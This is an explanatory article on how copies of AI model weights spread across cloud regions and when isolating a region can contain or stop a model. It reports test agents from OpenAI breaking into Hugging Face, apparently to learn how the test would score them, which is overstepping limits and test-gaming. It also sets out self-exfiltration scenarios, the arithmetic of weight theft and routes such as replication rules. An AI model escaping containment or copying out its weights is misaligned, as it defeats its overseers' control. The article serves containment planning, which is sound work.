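# Copies of AI models across cloud regions, and what isolating one region can achieve

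## What a cloud region is and what isolating one means

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and storage from data centers around the world. They organize these into regions, each a group of data centers in one area that the provider runs as a unit, largely independent of its other regions. Companies that develop large AI models rent capacity in many regions, often from several providers at once, and keep identical copies of a model in each. These copies complicate the emergency measure of cutting one region off the network when an AI system there does harm or seems about to. The effect depends on where the other copies are and what the people ordering the cut want to stop.

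### Regions and availability zones

Providers build most regions out of availability zones. In a white paper on fault isolation, AWS describes a zone as one or more data centers with their own power supply and network connections. Every AWS region has at least three zones, up to 60 miles (about 100 km) apart. At that distance, one fire or flood should not reach two zones, but a program can still write the same data to both at once with a delay of a few milliseconds.

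Google and Microsoft use the word "region" more loosely. Google also aims to put each region's three zones in three separate buildings, but Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* lists four regions (Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal) where the three zones still share one or two data centers. By the definition in Microsoft's *What are Azure regions?*, an Azure region may consist of a single data center, and not all of the 70-odd Azure regions have zones. An order to cut off "a region" can therefore apply to one building or to several sites across a metropolitan area.

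Cloud regions are independent by design. When AWS planned its second region, in Ireland, its engineers considered a single worldwide network in which customers could read and change any file from anywhere. They dropped the idea because an error could have spread between regions, as Amazon's Werner Vogels recalls in *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), on the blog All Things Distributed. AWS instead gave each region its own full set of services. At every provider, some functions still span regions, including parts of the systems that look up addresses and check identities, but a failure in one region should leave customers elsewhere unaffected.

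AWS does not replicate customers' resources across regions on its own, so a file created in one region exists only there unless the customer copies it or turns on a feature that does. Google strongly recommends that customers copy regional data to a second region in case of disaster. So if a model is present in ten regions, someone decided to put it there.

### One model and its copies

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026, in Abilene, Texas, at a site that runs on Oracle's cloud, according to its report *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

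A training run on this scale uses many machines for a long time, and some of them fail. Developers therefore save checkpoints so that they can resume training after a crash. A checkpoint holds the model's weights at that moment and the optimizer's data, a running record that the training procedure uses to decide how to adjust each weight next. Someone who just wants to use the model needs only the weights.

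A stored copy of a model is its weights or checkpoints on a disk. It can't process requests or send traffic by itself. To become a runnable copy, it needs accelerators (the specialized chips, mostly GPUs, that do the arithmetic), the software that drives them, and the keys to decrypt the files. A region may hold a stored copy for years without having the chips to run it. If the region has the chips and the keys, making the copy runnable is a matter of loading files.

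A serving deployment is a set of runnable copies of a model that a company uses to answer customers' requests. A single request can occupy several gigabytes of GPU memory, so one copy handles only tens of requests at a time, according to *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to balance language-model traffic between regions. A popular model therefore runs in many copies even inside one data center.

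OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in one company's cloud, but both Microsoft and AWS offer it to customers. Microsoft sells it through Foundry, its platform for AI models on Azure. AWS sells it through Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, and extended it to northern Virginia on June 11, 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 models now available in US East* (2026). On both platforms, a customer can choose a setting that lets the provider send a request to any region where the model is deployed. OpenAI's policy is to use several cloud companies, and its *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and CoreWeave among its suppliers of computing.

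### Why operators copy across regions

The oldest reason to keep copies in more than one region is to protect against losing a site. Using several zones protects against a fire in one building, and using a second region protects against an earthquake or grid failure that affects a whole area. For an AI developer, the file at risk may be a checkpoint that took thousands of chips weeks to produce.

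Distance to the user is another reason to run a model in several regions. A message between regions can take up to 200 milliseconds, according to Xia and colleagues, while a model close to its user typically begins its answer after several hundred milliseconds. Sending every request to one central site could therefore nearly double the wait for the first word. Serving from several regions also makes the operator less dependent on the supply of GPUs in any one of them.

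The use of spare capacity is more particular to AI. Ordinary web services handle a request in tens of milliseconds, so sending it to another continent would take longer than processing it, and operators process it nearby. A language model may need seconds or tens of seconds for a full answer, so an extra 200 milliseconds of travel adds little. The chips are also scarce and expensive, and operators commit to them for years at a time. Xia and colleagues give a price of $37.56 an hour for a machine with eight H100 GPUs on a three-year reservation, against $98.32 on demand. An operator that buys enough chips for the busiest hour in every region leaves many of them idle at night.

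Xia and colleagues measured this waste by sorting traffic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, by region. Load varied by factors of between 2.88 and 32.64 within single regions, but by a factor of only 1.29 across five regions combined, because the regions peak at different hours. Reserving enough machines for the combined peak cost 40.5% less than reserving enough for each region's own peak. A commercial provider's saving would differ, but it would come from the same time-zone differences. Providers already sell this arrangement. For example, AWS promises users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models higher throughput and lower costs if they let it route their requests between regions (*Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026).

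### Isolation and what it may be for

Isolating a region means cutting the network paths between it and everything outside it. Unlike switching the region off, this may leave the machines inside running. AWS sells a testing tool that can simulate small-scale versions of both. One test simulates a power failure in a single zone, which stops the customer's servers there. Another blocks traffic between a customer's application in one region and a second region, and pauses the copying of stored files and database entries between them, for three hours by default. The servers keep working during this test. An emergency isolation would also have to cut the region off from the public internet, private lines to other clouds and every other region.

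A lack of instructions would not stop machines in an isolated region, either. AWS designs its servers so that, once launched, they can run and even restart without the management systems that create and delete resources. This design is meant to keep servers running through failures, but it would work equally well for a runaway program. A model in an isolated region could keep computing with whatever data it had until someone shut it down or a service it depended on failed.

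People who call for isolation may have one of three aims in mind.

- **Stopping what the model does to the outside from that region.** Suppose that an agent, a program in which a model carries out a long task with tools such as a command line, runs on GPT-5.5 in northern Virginia and attacks other companies' computers. Cutting the region ends the traffic from there. It makes no difference to this result that GPT-5.5 also runs in fifty other places, if the copies there are doing ordinary work.
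- **Keeping in something that exists only there.** Suppose that, halfway through training, the newest checkpoint of GPT-5.5 had existed only on disks in Abilene. A cut made before anyone or anything copied it out would have kept the file where it was. The same holds for data that an agent has stolen and not yet sent on.
- **Stopping the model altogether.** Here the goal is that nobody, anywhere, gets another answer out of GPT-5.5, perhaps because its operators have found a dangerous flaw in the weights themselves.

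The first two can succeed with control over one region, because the harm, or the file, has to leave through that region's network connections. They can fail if an agent planted programs on outside machines before the cut, or if its operator keeps its task history, files and credentials in another region, where a fresh copy of the model can pick up the work. Isolation keeps a checkpoint inside only if it begins before a full copy reaches another region. The time available depends on the replication lag, the delay between data being written in one region and a complete copy existing in another.

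Stopping the model altogether requires reaching every runnable copy, and therefore knowing where they all are. The identical weights behave the same way in Virginia, in an Azure region in Europe and on OpenAI's own machines, so the model remains available as long as one runnable copy does. Stored copies count too, if somebody can load them onto accelerators. Isolating one region removes that region's share of the service but leaves the copies inside it running unattended.

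### Where response plans put targeted isolation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), by Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, offers the most explicit scheme so far for grading responses to AI emergencies. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The first level of its taxonomy separates the extremely costly cases, which call for a response plan, from the impossible ones, which only preparation can prevent. The second level divides the costly cases into adversarial incidents, in which a system works against its overseers, and accidental ones, such as many automated systems interacting faster than people can follow. The third level matches each type with a style of response. Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly. Adversarial incidents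 call for escalating measures, each of which stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

Three classes of severity apply across the taxonomy. Class 0 covers incidents that do not justify serious restrictions on critical infrastructure. For adversarial incidents in this class, Gruetzemacher lists enhanced monitoring, "targeted isolation" and the use of countermeasure AI. Class 0 measures can extend to a single facility. Class 1 adds network shutdowns and the closing of particular computing clusters or cloud regions. Class 2 involves shutting down power and production on a scale that would itself be a catastrophe. He proposes using a measure only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measure would do.

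Cutting off one data center is thus a Class 0 measure, while isolating a typical region, which has three or more data centers, is a Class 1 measure. Gruetzemacher concedes that the boundaries are not sharp. He also doubts that measures of this middle size will often fit, because an incident that has spread beyond one data center probably involves many agents or many copies. He expects the necessary response to such an incident to involve far more than two or three sites. If he is right, isolating one region will often be either more than the incident needs or far less. He supports this with reasoning about hypothetical incidents and gives no data.

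One of Gruetzemacher's scenarios does suit a fast local cut. He calls it the self-exfiltration window, a short period in which a capable system has escaped its controls but has not yet set itself up elsewhere and still depends on computers that people can identify. The model is then like the file that exists in only one place. For a system that has already spread, he warns, Class 1 measures assume that it still needs infrastructure the authorities can reach, and somebody has to check that assumption.

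Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers and there is no single plug to pull, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026. One copy of a large model may run on many chips in the same building, and cutting that building's power would stop all of them. A complete stop is difficult because there are many copies in different buildings under different owners. Most of the safeguards that Axios describes act on agents rather than places. For instance, OpenAI's responders must pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. Similarly, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives drafted in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to shut down or slow a dangerous model, according to Politico's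 *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

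## Listing the stored copies and how quickly they are made

Isolating a region contains a file only if no complete copy exists elsewhere. Most stored copies of a model come from two routine processes. Storage services copy files between regions in the background, and training runs periodically save checkpoints. Both run on settings that an engineer may have chosen months earlier, so the people responding to an emergency may not know which copies exist or how recent they are.

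### How storage services copy files between regions

Developers typically keep weights and checkpoints in object storage, a service that holds files in named containers, which Amazon and Google call buckets. Examples are Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage. All three store a new file in one region and confirm the upload. If the customer has chosen a setting that includes a second region, the service then copies the file there. Confirming before copying keeps uploads fast, because the customer's program doesn't have to wait for a reply from hundreds of miles away. It also creates replication lag, a period when the newest file exists in only one region.

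In S3, the customer attaches a replication rule to a bucket. The rule names a destination bucket and can select files by tag or by the first part of their names. S3 then copies every new file that matches. According to AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?*, it doesn't copy older files unless the customer starts a separate batch job for them. By default, S3 also doesn't copy replicas on to another bucket. If one rule copies from Virginia to Ohio and another copies from Ohio to Oregon, a file uploaded in Virginia reaches Ohio but not Oregon. S3 doesn't copy files in the deep archive classes until the customer restores them.

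Google builds the copying into the bucket. A customer can create a dual-region bucket and pick the two regions, or create a multi-region bucket and let Google choose data centers at least 100 miles apart within a large area. Google confirms an upload once it has stored the file in two zones of one region, then copies it to another region. If the first region goes down before that copy is complete, nobody can reach the file until the region recovers, according to Google Cloud's *Data availability and durability*. Google also offers cross-bucket replication, which works more like S3's replication rules.

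On Azure, redundancy is set for a whole storage account. With geo-redundant storage, Azure keeps three copies in the primary region and then makes three more in a single location in a second region. Microsoft pairs the second region with the first, and the customer can't change it. The customer can't read the copies in the second region until a failover makes that region the primary one, unless the account has read access enabled. Customers who want to choose the destination can set rules that copy selected files to one or two other accounts in any region.

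The companies state the following times for these services. The first row comes from AWS's *Meeting compliance requirements with S3 Replication Time Control* and the last from Microsoft's *Azure Storage Geo Priority Replication*.

| Service and option | Stated time until the second region has the file | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| S3 with Replication Time Control | Most files in seconds, 99.9% within 15 minutes | Guarantee lapses above 1 Gbit/s unless AWS raises the quota |
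| Google dual-region or multi-region, default | 99.9% within 1 hour, all within 12 hours | Design targets; most files take minutes |
| Google turbo replication | All within 15 minutes, whatever their size | Design target; dual-region buckets only |
| Google cross-bucket replication | Commonly minutes to tens of minutes for files under 1 GiB | No upper limit; larger files take longer |
| Azure geo-redundant storage | Typically under 15 minutes | No guarantee |
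| Azure Geo Priority Replication | Lag of 15 minutes or less for 99.0% of the month | Guarantee lapses above 1 Gbit/s |

The guarantees are commercial terms. Under the *Amazon S3 Replication Time Control Feature Service Level Agreement*, AWS credits customers 10% of the fee for the time-control option if fewer than 99.9% of their files cross within 15 minutes in a month, rising to the full fee if fewer than 95% do. Azure's 99.0% guarantee allows lag to exceed its limit for up to 7.2 hours in a 30-day month.

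Customers use these figures to estimate how much recent data they could lose in a disaster. Someone planning to isolate a region instead needs to know the shortest time in which a copy could leave it. The 15 minutes and 12 hours are upper limits, and a file of a few gigabytes may cross in seconds, so a planner who counts on having 15 minutes to act will often be too late.

The providers also report how far copying has progressed. S3 reports how many files and bytes are waiting to be copied. Azure reports a Last Sync Time, the time up to which the two regions match. Google reports the share of files that missed their target copying time. A responder who can see these measurements before isolating a region can tell whether doing so would keep any data in. The measurements are less precise for a single large file. For example, Microsoft says that Azure's rule-based copying shows whether a file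 has finished copying, but not what percentage has been copied.

### Why deleting the original may leave the copy

Providers limit how far deletions spread so that replicated data survives mistakes and sabotage as well as fires. In S3, deleting a file in the ordinary way only adds a delete marker, which hides the file but keeps its data as an old version. Under replication rules in the current format, S3 doesn't copy the marker to the destination bucket by default, so the file there stays visible and usable. Customers can choose to copy the markers, but AWS says the 15-minute guarantee doesn't cover them. Rules in an older format do copy markers that users create.

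A customer can also delete a particular version of a file. S3 then removes it only from the source bucket, to protect against malicious deletions. Automatic cleanup also affects only the bucket it is set up on. If a developer sets the source bucket to delete checkpoints after 30 days but forgets to do the same for the destination, the source will hold a month of checkpoints while the destination holds every checkpoint since replication began.

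Google's dual-region bucket is a single bucket, so a deletion applies to both regions. Google keeps deleted files for seven days by default, and customers can extend this to 90 days. During this period nobody can read the file, but someone with permission can restore it. Customers cannot shorten the period for a file they have already deleted, because the period in force at deletion still applies, according to Google Cloud. To erase weights at once, an operator has to turn this retention off, wait up to 30 seconds for the change to take effect, and then delete the file. If the bucket also keeps old versions, those exist independently of the current file, and their number has no default limit, according to Google Cloud. Cross-bucket replication does not copy deletions.

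In a geo-redundant Azure account, Azure copies changes from the first region to the second, along with deleted files it is still holding for possible recovery, according to Microsoft Azure. The customer sets the recovery period at between 1 and 365 days. If the account also keeps versions, a deleted file becomes a previous version and stays until someone deletes that version, according to Microsoft. Azure's rule-based copying requires both accounts to keep versions, so the copy of a deleted file also becomes a previous version at the destination. If the customer has locked files there against changes for a set period, Azure may delete the original but fail to delete the copy.

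Once a region's network paths are down, a deletion made there can't reach any other region, whatever the replication settings. To erase every copy of a model, an operator therefore has to delete it separately in each region or let replication finish spreading the deletion before cutting the network.

### What training runs save, and where

A checkpoint is much larger than the weights alone because it also includes the optimizer's data. *LayerCheck* (2026), a paper on saving checkpoints more efficiently, uses the example of the Adam family of optimizers, which store two extra numbers for every parameter. One is a running average of the recent adjustments training called for, and the other is a running average of their squares. Together with the parameter itself, that makes 12 bytes per parameter at 4 bytes per number, a common precision. A company that only uses the model to answer requests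 can often store each parameter in 1 or 2 bytes.

For a model with a trillion parameters, a checkpoint of this kind is 12 terabytes (TB), and saving it to disk can leave expensive chips idle. Engineers therefore save often to fast memory close by and less often to slower storage further away. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three levels. It keeps small checkpoints, which record only what has changed, in the memory of the training machine and of other machines in the cluster. In the background, it moves full checkpoints to remote storage that survives a power failure. The run can recover from nearby memory if one chip crashes, or from remote storage if the whole cluster goes down. In tests with models of up to 40 billion parameters, a checkpoint took less than 10 seconds from start to finish. Leading models are probably far larger, so this timing may not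 apply to them.

Isolating or powering off a region affects the checkpoint levels differently. Checkpoints in memory survive isolation but disappear when the machines lose power, and they normally stay within the cluster. "Remote" storage is outside the training machines but may be in the same region. A checkpoint usually reaches another region only if it is saved to a bucket with replication turned on or if someone copies it by hand. Large developers rarely publish which of their checkpoints they replicate.

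People also copy checkpoints by hand for reasons other than safety. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), another paper on checkpoint systems, mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), adapting a model to a new task, and merging states from different points in training. Each of these jobs begins by loading a checkpoint, perhaps on a cluster with free chips in another region, and that copy would not appear in any replication rule.

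In a large run, common training software has all the GPUs save their own parts of a checkpoint in parallel, as the same paper explains, so the checkpoint consists of many files. It is complete in the second region only when the last file arrives, which can be much later than a typical file. If a checkpoint has 1,000 files and each has a 99.9% chance of crossing within 15 minutes, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Delays actually come in clusters, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a guarantee for 99.9% of files is not a guarantee for 99.9% of checkpoints. Running the model requires only the weights, which make up a third of the checkpoint.

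*LayerCheck* proposes a scheme that makes the newest checkpoint harder to identify. Some layers of a model change faster than others during training, so the scheme saves fast-changing layers often and slow-changing ones rarely. After a crash, it combines the latest saved state of each layer, even though the states were saved at different times. If a storage service replicated these files to another region, someone there could likewise assemble a working model from them, even though no complete checkpoint was ever copied there as a unit.

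### Runs that span several sites

Some training runs are too large for one site. Amazon opened Project Rainier with nearly half a million of its own Trainium2 chips across several data centers in the United States, including a site in St. Joseph County, Indiana. Anthropic uses it to train and run its Claude models. Amazon describes a network that connects the chips inside and between data centers, but does not say what each site stores. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that a dedicated network connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same training job.

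How engineers divide the training work determines what each site holds. In data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each step, the groups exchange the adjustments they calculated and all apply the average, which keeps the copies identical. In model parallelism, each chip holds only part of the model and passes intermediate results to others. This requires constant, fast communication, so engineers prefer to keep these chips in one building.

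According to Google's technical report on its first Gemini models (2023), Google trained the largest one across more than one data center, using model parallelism inside each large group of chips and data parallelism between the groups. It also kept spare copies of the training state in memory, so that the run could recover from a hardware failure without reading a checkpoint from storage. Isolating one site in a run like this would not contain the weights, because the other sites have the same weights as of the last step they completed together. Training makes these copies without a storage service, and the replication lag is the length of one training step.

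With DiLoCo, a training method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their results, so each has a complete but slightly different model. If engineers did split one model between sites, cutting the connection would stop the run and leave each side with only part of the model. Anyone outside the isolated region who had a recent checkpoint could still replace the missing part. For a multi-site run, the inventory has to record whether each site holds the full model.

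### How long a copy takes

The shortest time in which a model can leave a region is its size divided by the available bandwidth:

t = 8 × P × b ÷ B

Here P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes stored per parameter, B is the bandwidth in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), a speed that connections between large data centers can exceed. The table gives the same calculation for a trillion-parameter model at three storage sizes.

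| What someone copies | Size | At 100 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights, half a byte per parameter | 0.5 TB | 40 seconds | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| Weights, 1 byte per parameter | 1 TB | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| Full checkpoint, 12 bytes per parameter | 12 TB | 16 minutes | 27 hours | 111 days |

Disks and network protocols make real transfers somewhat slower, but a thief can combine the bandwidth of several connections. Compression makes the model slightly worse, which a thief might accept to save time.

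The formula also shows that the 15-minute guarantees provide little assurance for a model of this size. At 1 Gbit/s, about 113 gigabytes can cross in 15 minutes, roughly a ninth of the 1 TB file. Copying the whole file in that time would take 8.9 Gbit/s, and a full checkpoint would need 107 Gbit/s. Above 1 Gbit/s, Microsoft's guarantee lapses, and so does AWS's unless the customer has had the quota raised. The copy may still be fast, but neither company promises that it will be. The lag for a large model could thus be anything from a minute or two to many hours, so somebody has to measure it for the actual bucket, ideally before an emergency.

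Developers can also use the formula to set a bandwidth limit low enough that copying the weights would take too long to go unnoticed. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to do this, when it introduced more than 100 security measures with Claude Opus 4. It limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, and explains that the large size of the weights then helps the defenders. It eventually wants the limits to be so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and didn't publish the limit.

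A very low limit is hard to apply everywhere. A site that sends out 1,000 answers per second at 3 kilobytes each needs 24 Mbit/s for ordinary traffic alone. The developer also has to move weights to new serving regions, and a nine-day wait would delay product launches. A limit of 10 Mbit/s is therefore more practical for the places where weights are stored than for a public service, and developers need an approved, faster route for their own copies.

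That faster route may be a weak point. Storage replication can run over the provider's own network, where a cap on the developer's internet connection might not apply. A replication rule can also send files to someone else's account, and Google lists sharing data with a vendor or partner among the uses for its cross-bucket copying. Microsoft blocks rules between different organizations by default for storage accounts created since December 15, 2023, though an administrator can allow them. An attacker who gains permission to create a replication rule might be able to have the provider send the file for them. Whoever caps outbound traffic should also control who can change these rules.

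### Copy time against detection time

How long a copy takes, whether 80 seconds or nine days, matters only in comparison with how long people take to notice a problem. In the most detailed recent case, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were the likely source.

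The attack was not a theft of OpenAI's weights. METR, which tests AI systems and investigated the incident, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test would score them. The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* nevertheless argues that companies should have to show after every escape that no copy of the model got out, and it calls on OpenAI to do so. Its author gives no evidence that a copy got out and doesn't think it very likely. An agent that escapes from its test environment doesn't automatically have access to its weights, since the environment usually contains its tools while separate machines run the model. To take the weights, it would also have to break into those machines or the storage behind them.

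A hypothetical copy of a 1 TB file that began on July 11 would have finished within the nine days to July 20 at any speed above about 10 Mbit/s. At 1 Gbit/s, it would have taken a little over two hours. Isolating the region on July 20 would therefore have contained the file only if nobody had tried to copy it, or if the copy was running at less than about 10 Mbit/s. A copy of a full 12 TB checkpoint would still have been unfinished on July 20 at any speed below about 123 Mbit/s.

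Faster detection allows much higher limits. To copy 1 TB within the 30 minutes that OpenAI's responders have to dismiss an alarm or pause the agent, an agent would need about 4.4 Gbit/s. With a total limit of 1 Gbit/s, it would have copied about a fifth of the file when the pause took effect, assuming the alarm went off as the copying began. If monitoring doesn't flag the copying right away, the 30 minutes start later, possibly after the whole file has been copied.

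A company can check its own arrangements by multiplying its outbound transfer limit by the longest time an intruder might go unnoticed, then comparing the result with the size of its smallest usable copy. If the copy is no larger than the result, isolation is too slow to contain a theft, and the company needs a lower limit or quicker detection. Routine replication makes the comparison less favorable because it begins as soon as the file exists and raises no alarm.

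### When isolation still catches the only copy

Isolating a region is most useful when a new checkpoint hasn't finished copying, but how useful depends on the previous checkpoint. Suppose that a run saves a full 12 TB checkpoint every hour and that replication takes 16 minutes. At a random moment, the chance that the newest checkpoint is still incomplete in the other region is 16 in 60, or about 27%. Isolating the region then stops that checkpoint from finishing its copy, but the other region still has the one from an hour earlier. This holds back at most 76 minutes of training, which usually won't include an important change. Isolation achieves much more when a run has only just begun saving to a replicated bucket, or when its developer copies only a few milestone checkpoints.

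Isolation is more effective when a site does not replicate its data elsewhere. A developer worried about theft may deliberately keep an unreleased model at one site. If nobody has manually copied the weights and no other site took part in the training, isolating that site contains the entire model. This tends to change when the developer prepares to offer the model to customers, since it will then want runnable copies in many regions.

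Older files can be sole copies too. S3 replication rules skip files that were in the bucket before the rule was created, and Azure's rules do the same unless the customer chooses otherwise. A developer may therefore have last month's checkpoints in two regions but last year's model in only one, even though the bucket's settings show that replication is on. Deep-archived files in S3 can also be sole copies when replication is on.

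If the isolated region holds the only copy of a file, the file is contained only while the region stays cut off. Replication settings remain in force, so files waiting to be copied may start moving to other regions as soon as the network returns. Before reconnecting, someone with access inside the region has to switch off replication or delete the file, including its old versions. In Google's dual-region buckets, replication is part of the bucket itself, so it is safer to delete the file before reconnecting.

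### An inventory of stored copies

An operator can prepare for this decision by listing the stored copies of each important model in advance. For every copy, the list should give the region, the owner of the account, the time of the last complete copy, and whether deleting the original would remove it. It should cover these places:

- The primary store, meaning the bucket or storage account where the developer first saves the weights, together with its redundancy setting and the people who can change it.
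- Replicas in the second region of a dual-region bucket, the paired Azure region and the destination of every replication rule. This includes rules that the developer has since removed, because the files they copied may still be there, and destinations that belong to another company.
- Backups, which may be outside the developer's own account. Azure's vaulted backup keeps an off-site copy in an account that Microsoft controls, according to Microsoft, and it includes all versions of a file and has its own retention period, as Microsoft explains. Azure may also be able to recover an entire storage account for 14 days after its deletion.
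- Old versions, snapshots and deleted files that the service is still holding for recovery. Ordinary file listings often leave them out, so the operator has to ask for them explicitly.
- Checkpoints in memory, on the training machines' own disks and in remote storage, at every site that took part in the run, plus those that other teams copied for further training.
- Converted formats, such as compressed weights or files prepared for a particular type of chip. They have different names, sizes and checksums from the original, so a search for the original file won't find them.
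- Caches on the servers that answer requests, where the weights sit on local disks and in memory. Storage records don't show these, and deleting the file in the bucket doesn't clear them.

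## Finding where a deployed model can run and how requests are rerouted

A stored copy of a model can't answer requests until someone loads it onto accelerators. For most commercial models the cloud provider does this, and customers see only the address they send requests to. The address often contains the name of a region, but the accelerators that compute the answer may be in another region.

### Why each serving region holds all the weights

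A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the accelerators compute every token from the model's weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but which ones they use changes from token to token, so all the weights must be quickly accessible. Copying a 1 TB model between regions takes 80 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, but customers expect an answer to begin in about a second, so operators keep the weights in accelerator memory for as long as they offer the model in a region.

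Splitting one copy of a model between two regions would be too slow, much as it is in training. If each region held half of the model's layers, every token would need one message in each direction. At up to 200 milliseconds per message, the messages for a 500-token answer could take 200 seconds.

*KVCompass* (Ling, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes the usual layout. Each worker, a running instance of the model, holds a full copy on one or more GPUs. Each region has its own workers, which serve the model independently of other regions. According to the paper, major providers increasingly deploy the same model across tens of regions.

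A region that holds the weights only on disk can start serving within minutes. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) timed startup for several openly available models. It took around 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for models with about 70 billion and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. Once running, the models took 0.08 to 0.81 seconds to produce the first token of an answer to a 1,000-token request.

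The share of start-up time spent loading weights depends on where they are stored. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) reports that loading time grows in direct proportion to model size. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model with its weights already on a fast local disk spent only 6.9 of its 74.3 start-up seconds loading them, and most of the rest compiling and setting up the software. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model took 201 or 138 seconds to start, depending on the type of storage, but only 11 seconds when an earlier start had left the weights in the server's main memory.

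For an emergency, the list of regions should include those that serve the model today and any others that have the weights, the keys and some free accelerators. Yuan and colleagues note that providers share their GPUs among many models and load a model when demand for it jumps, so software could add capacity in another region before anyone has discussed it.

### One request through Amazon Bedrock

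A Bedrock customer can call a model in a single region or through what AWS calls an inference profile, which combines a model with a set of regions where Bedrock may run it. A geographic profile covers a group of regions, such as several in the United States. A global profile, such as the one for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, covers all of AWS's commercial regions, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*.

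1. The program sends its request to Bedrock's address in northern Virginia. This is the entry region, which AWS calls the source Region. The company chose it with one setting in its code.
2. Bedrock checks whether the program has permission to use the model in this way.
3. Bedrock picks the processing region, which AWS calls the destination Region. By default it tries the entry region first, but it also takes account of free capacity, delay and whether the model is available, as AWS's *Unlock global AI inference scalability using new global cross-Region inference* explains.
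4. If Bedrock picks Oregon, it encrypts the request and sends it there over AWS's own network. Accelerators in Oregon compute the answer, and Bedrock returns it through northern Virginia.
5. AWS writes the log entries in northern Virginia only. CloudTrail, its record of activity in a customer's account, names the processing region in a field called `inferenceRegion`.

*Securing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, includes a sample entry of this kind from October 2025, for a call that was received in Sydney and ran in Melbourne.

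Little of the customer's data normally stays in the processing region. However, when AWS keeps prompts and answers for abuse detection, it keeps them in that region, according to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*. The region may be one the customer never enabled in its account.

Logs stay in the region where a request enters, so isolating northern Virginia would also cut investigators off from the record of where its customers' requests ran, unless those customers had copied their logs elsewhere. Investigators may need that record to decide which region to look at next.

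Customers can look up which regions a Bedrock inference profile includes with the `GetInferenceProfile` command. AWS never changes the list for a geographic profile, but it adds regions to global profiles over time, so an old list for a global profile may be incomplete. The list doesn't show how many copies of a model each region runs or whether the region has spare capacity. Global routing costs about 10% less than geographic routing, which gives customers without legal limits on where their data goes a reason to choose it.

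### A ban on one region doesn't stop global routing from using it

Many companies use a service control policy, a rule that limits what anyone in their accounts can do, to block AWS regions they haven't approved. The policy usually compares a value called `aws:RequestedRegion` with a list of region names. In an ordinary call, this value is the region that receives the call.

Global routing doesn't follow this pattern. According to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, Bedrock checks three permissions for every request:

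- permission to use the global profile, for which the region value is the entry region;
- permission to use the model in the entry region, with the same value;
- permission to use the model globally, for which the region value is the word `unspecified`.

Bedrock doesn't check the name of the region it picks. If the company denies every request whose region value is `us-west-2` (Oregon), it blocks calls that enter in Oregon. But a call that enters in northern Virginia passes, because its three region values are `us-east-1`, `us-east-1` and `unspecified`, and Bedrock may then run it in Oregon.

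By contrast, a geographic profile names every region it may use. The US profile for Claude Sonnet 4.5, called from northern Virginia, covers northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. If a company denies any one of the three, the request fails, even though the other two are allowed. The table shows how several rules affect a call that enters in northern Virginia.

| The company's rule | Global profile | US geographic profile |
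|---|---|---|
| Deny Oregon by name | Works, and may run in Oregon | Fails |
| Deny every region except northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon | Fails, because `unspecified` isn't on the list | Works |
| The same, with `unspecified` added to the exceptions | Works, and may run in any commercial region | Works |
| Deny Bedrock when the region is `unspecified` and the profile is global | Fails | Works |

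To switch off global routing, AWS recommends the last of these rules. It denies all Bedrock actions (`bedrock:*`) when `aws:RequestedRegion` equals `unspecified` and `bedrock:InferenceProfileArn`, which identifies the profile, matches `arn:aws:bedrock:*:*:inference-profile/global.*`. A company can also stop a particular user from making global calls by removing any one of the three permissions those calls require. The explicit denial is safer because it still applies if a colleague later restores the permission by mistake.

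None of these rules lets a company exclude Oregon while keeping global routing. The region value is `unspecified` no matter where Bedrock runs the request, so a rule based on it can only allow every region or none. AWS controls the routing and could presumably exclude Oregon for everyone. In an emergency, asking AWS to keep work away from one region would therefore be more practical than persuading each customer to turn off global routing.

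### Microsoft Foundry and its "primary region"

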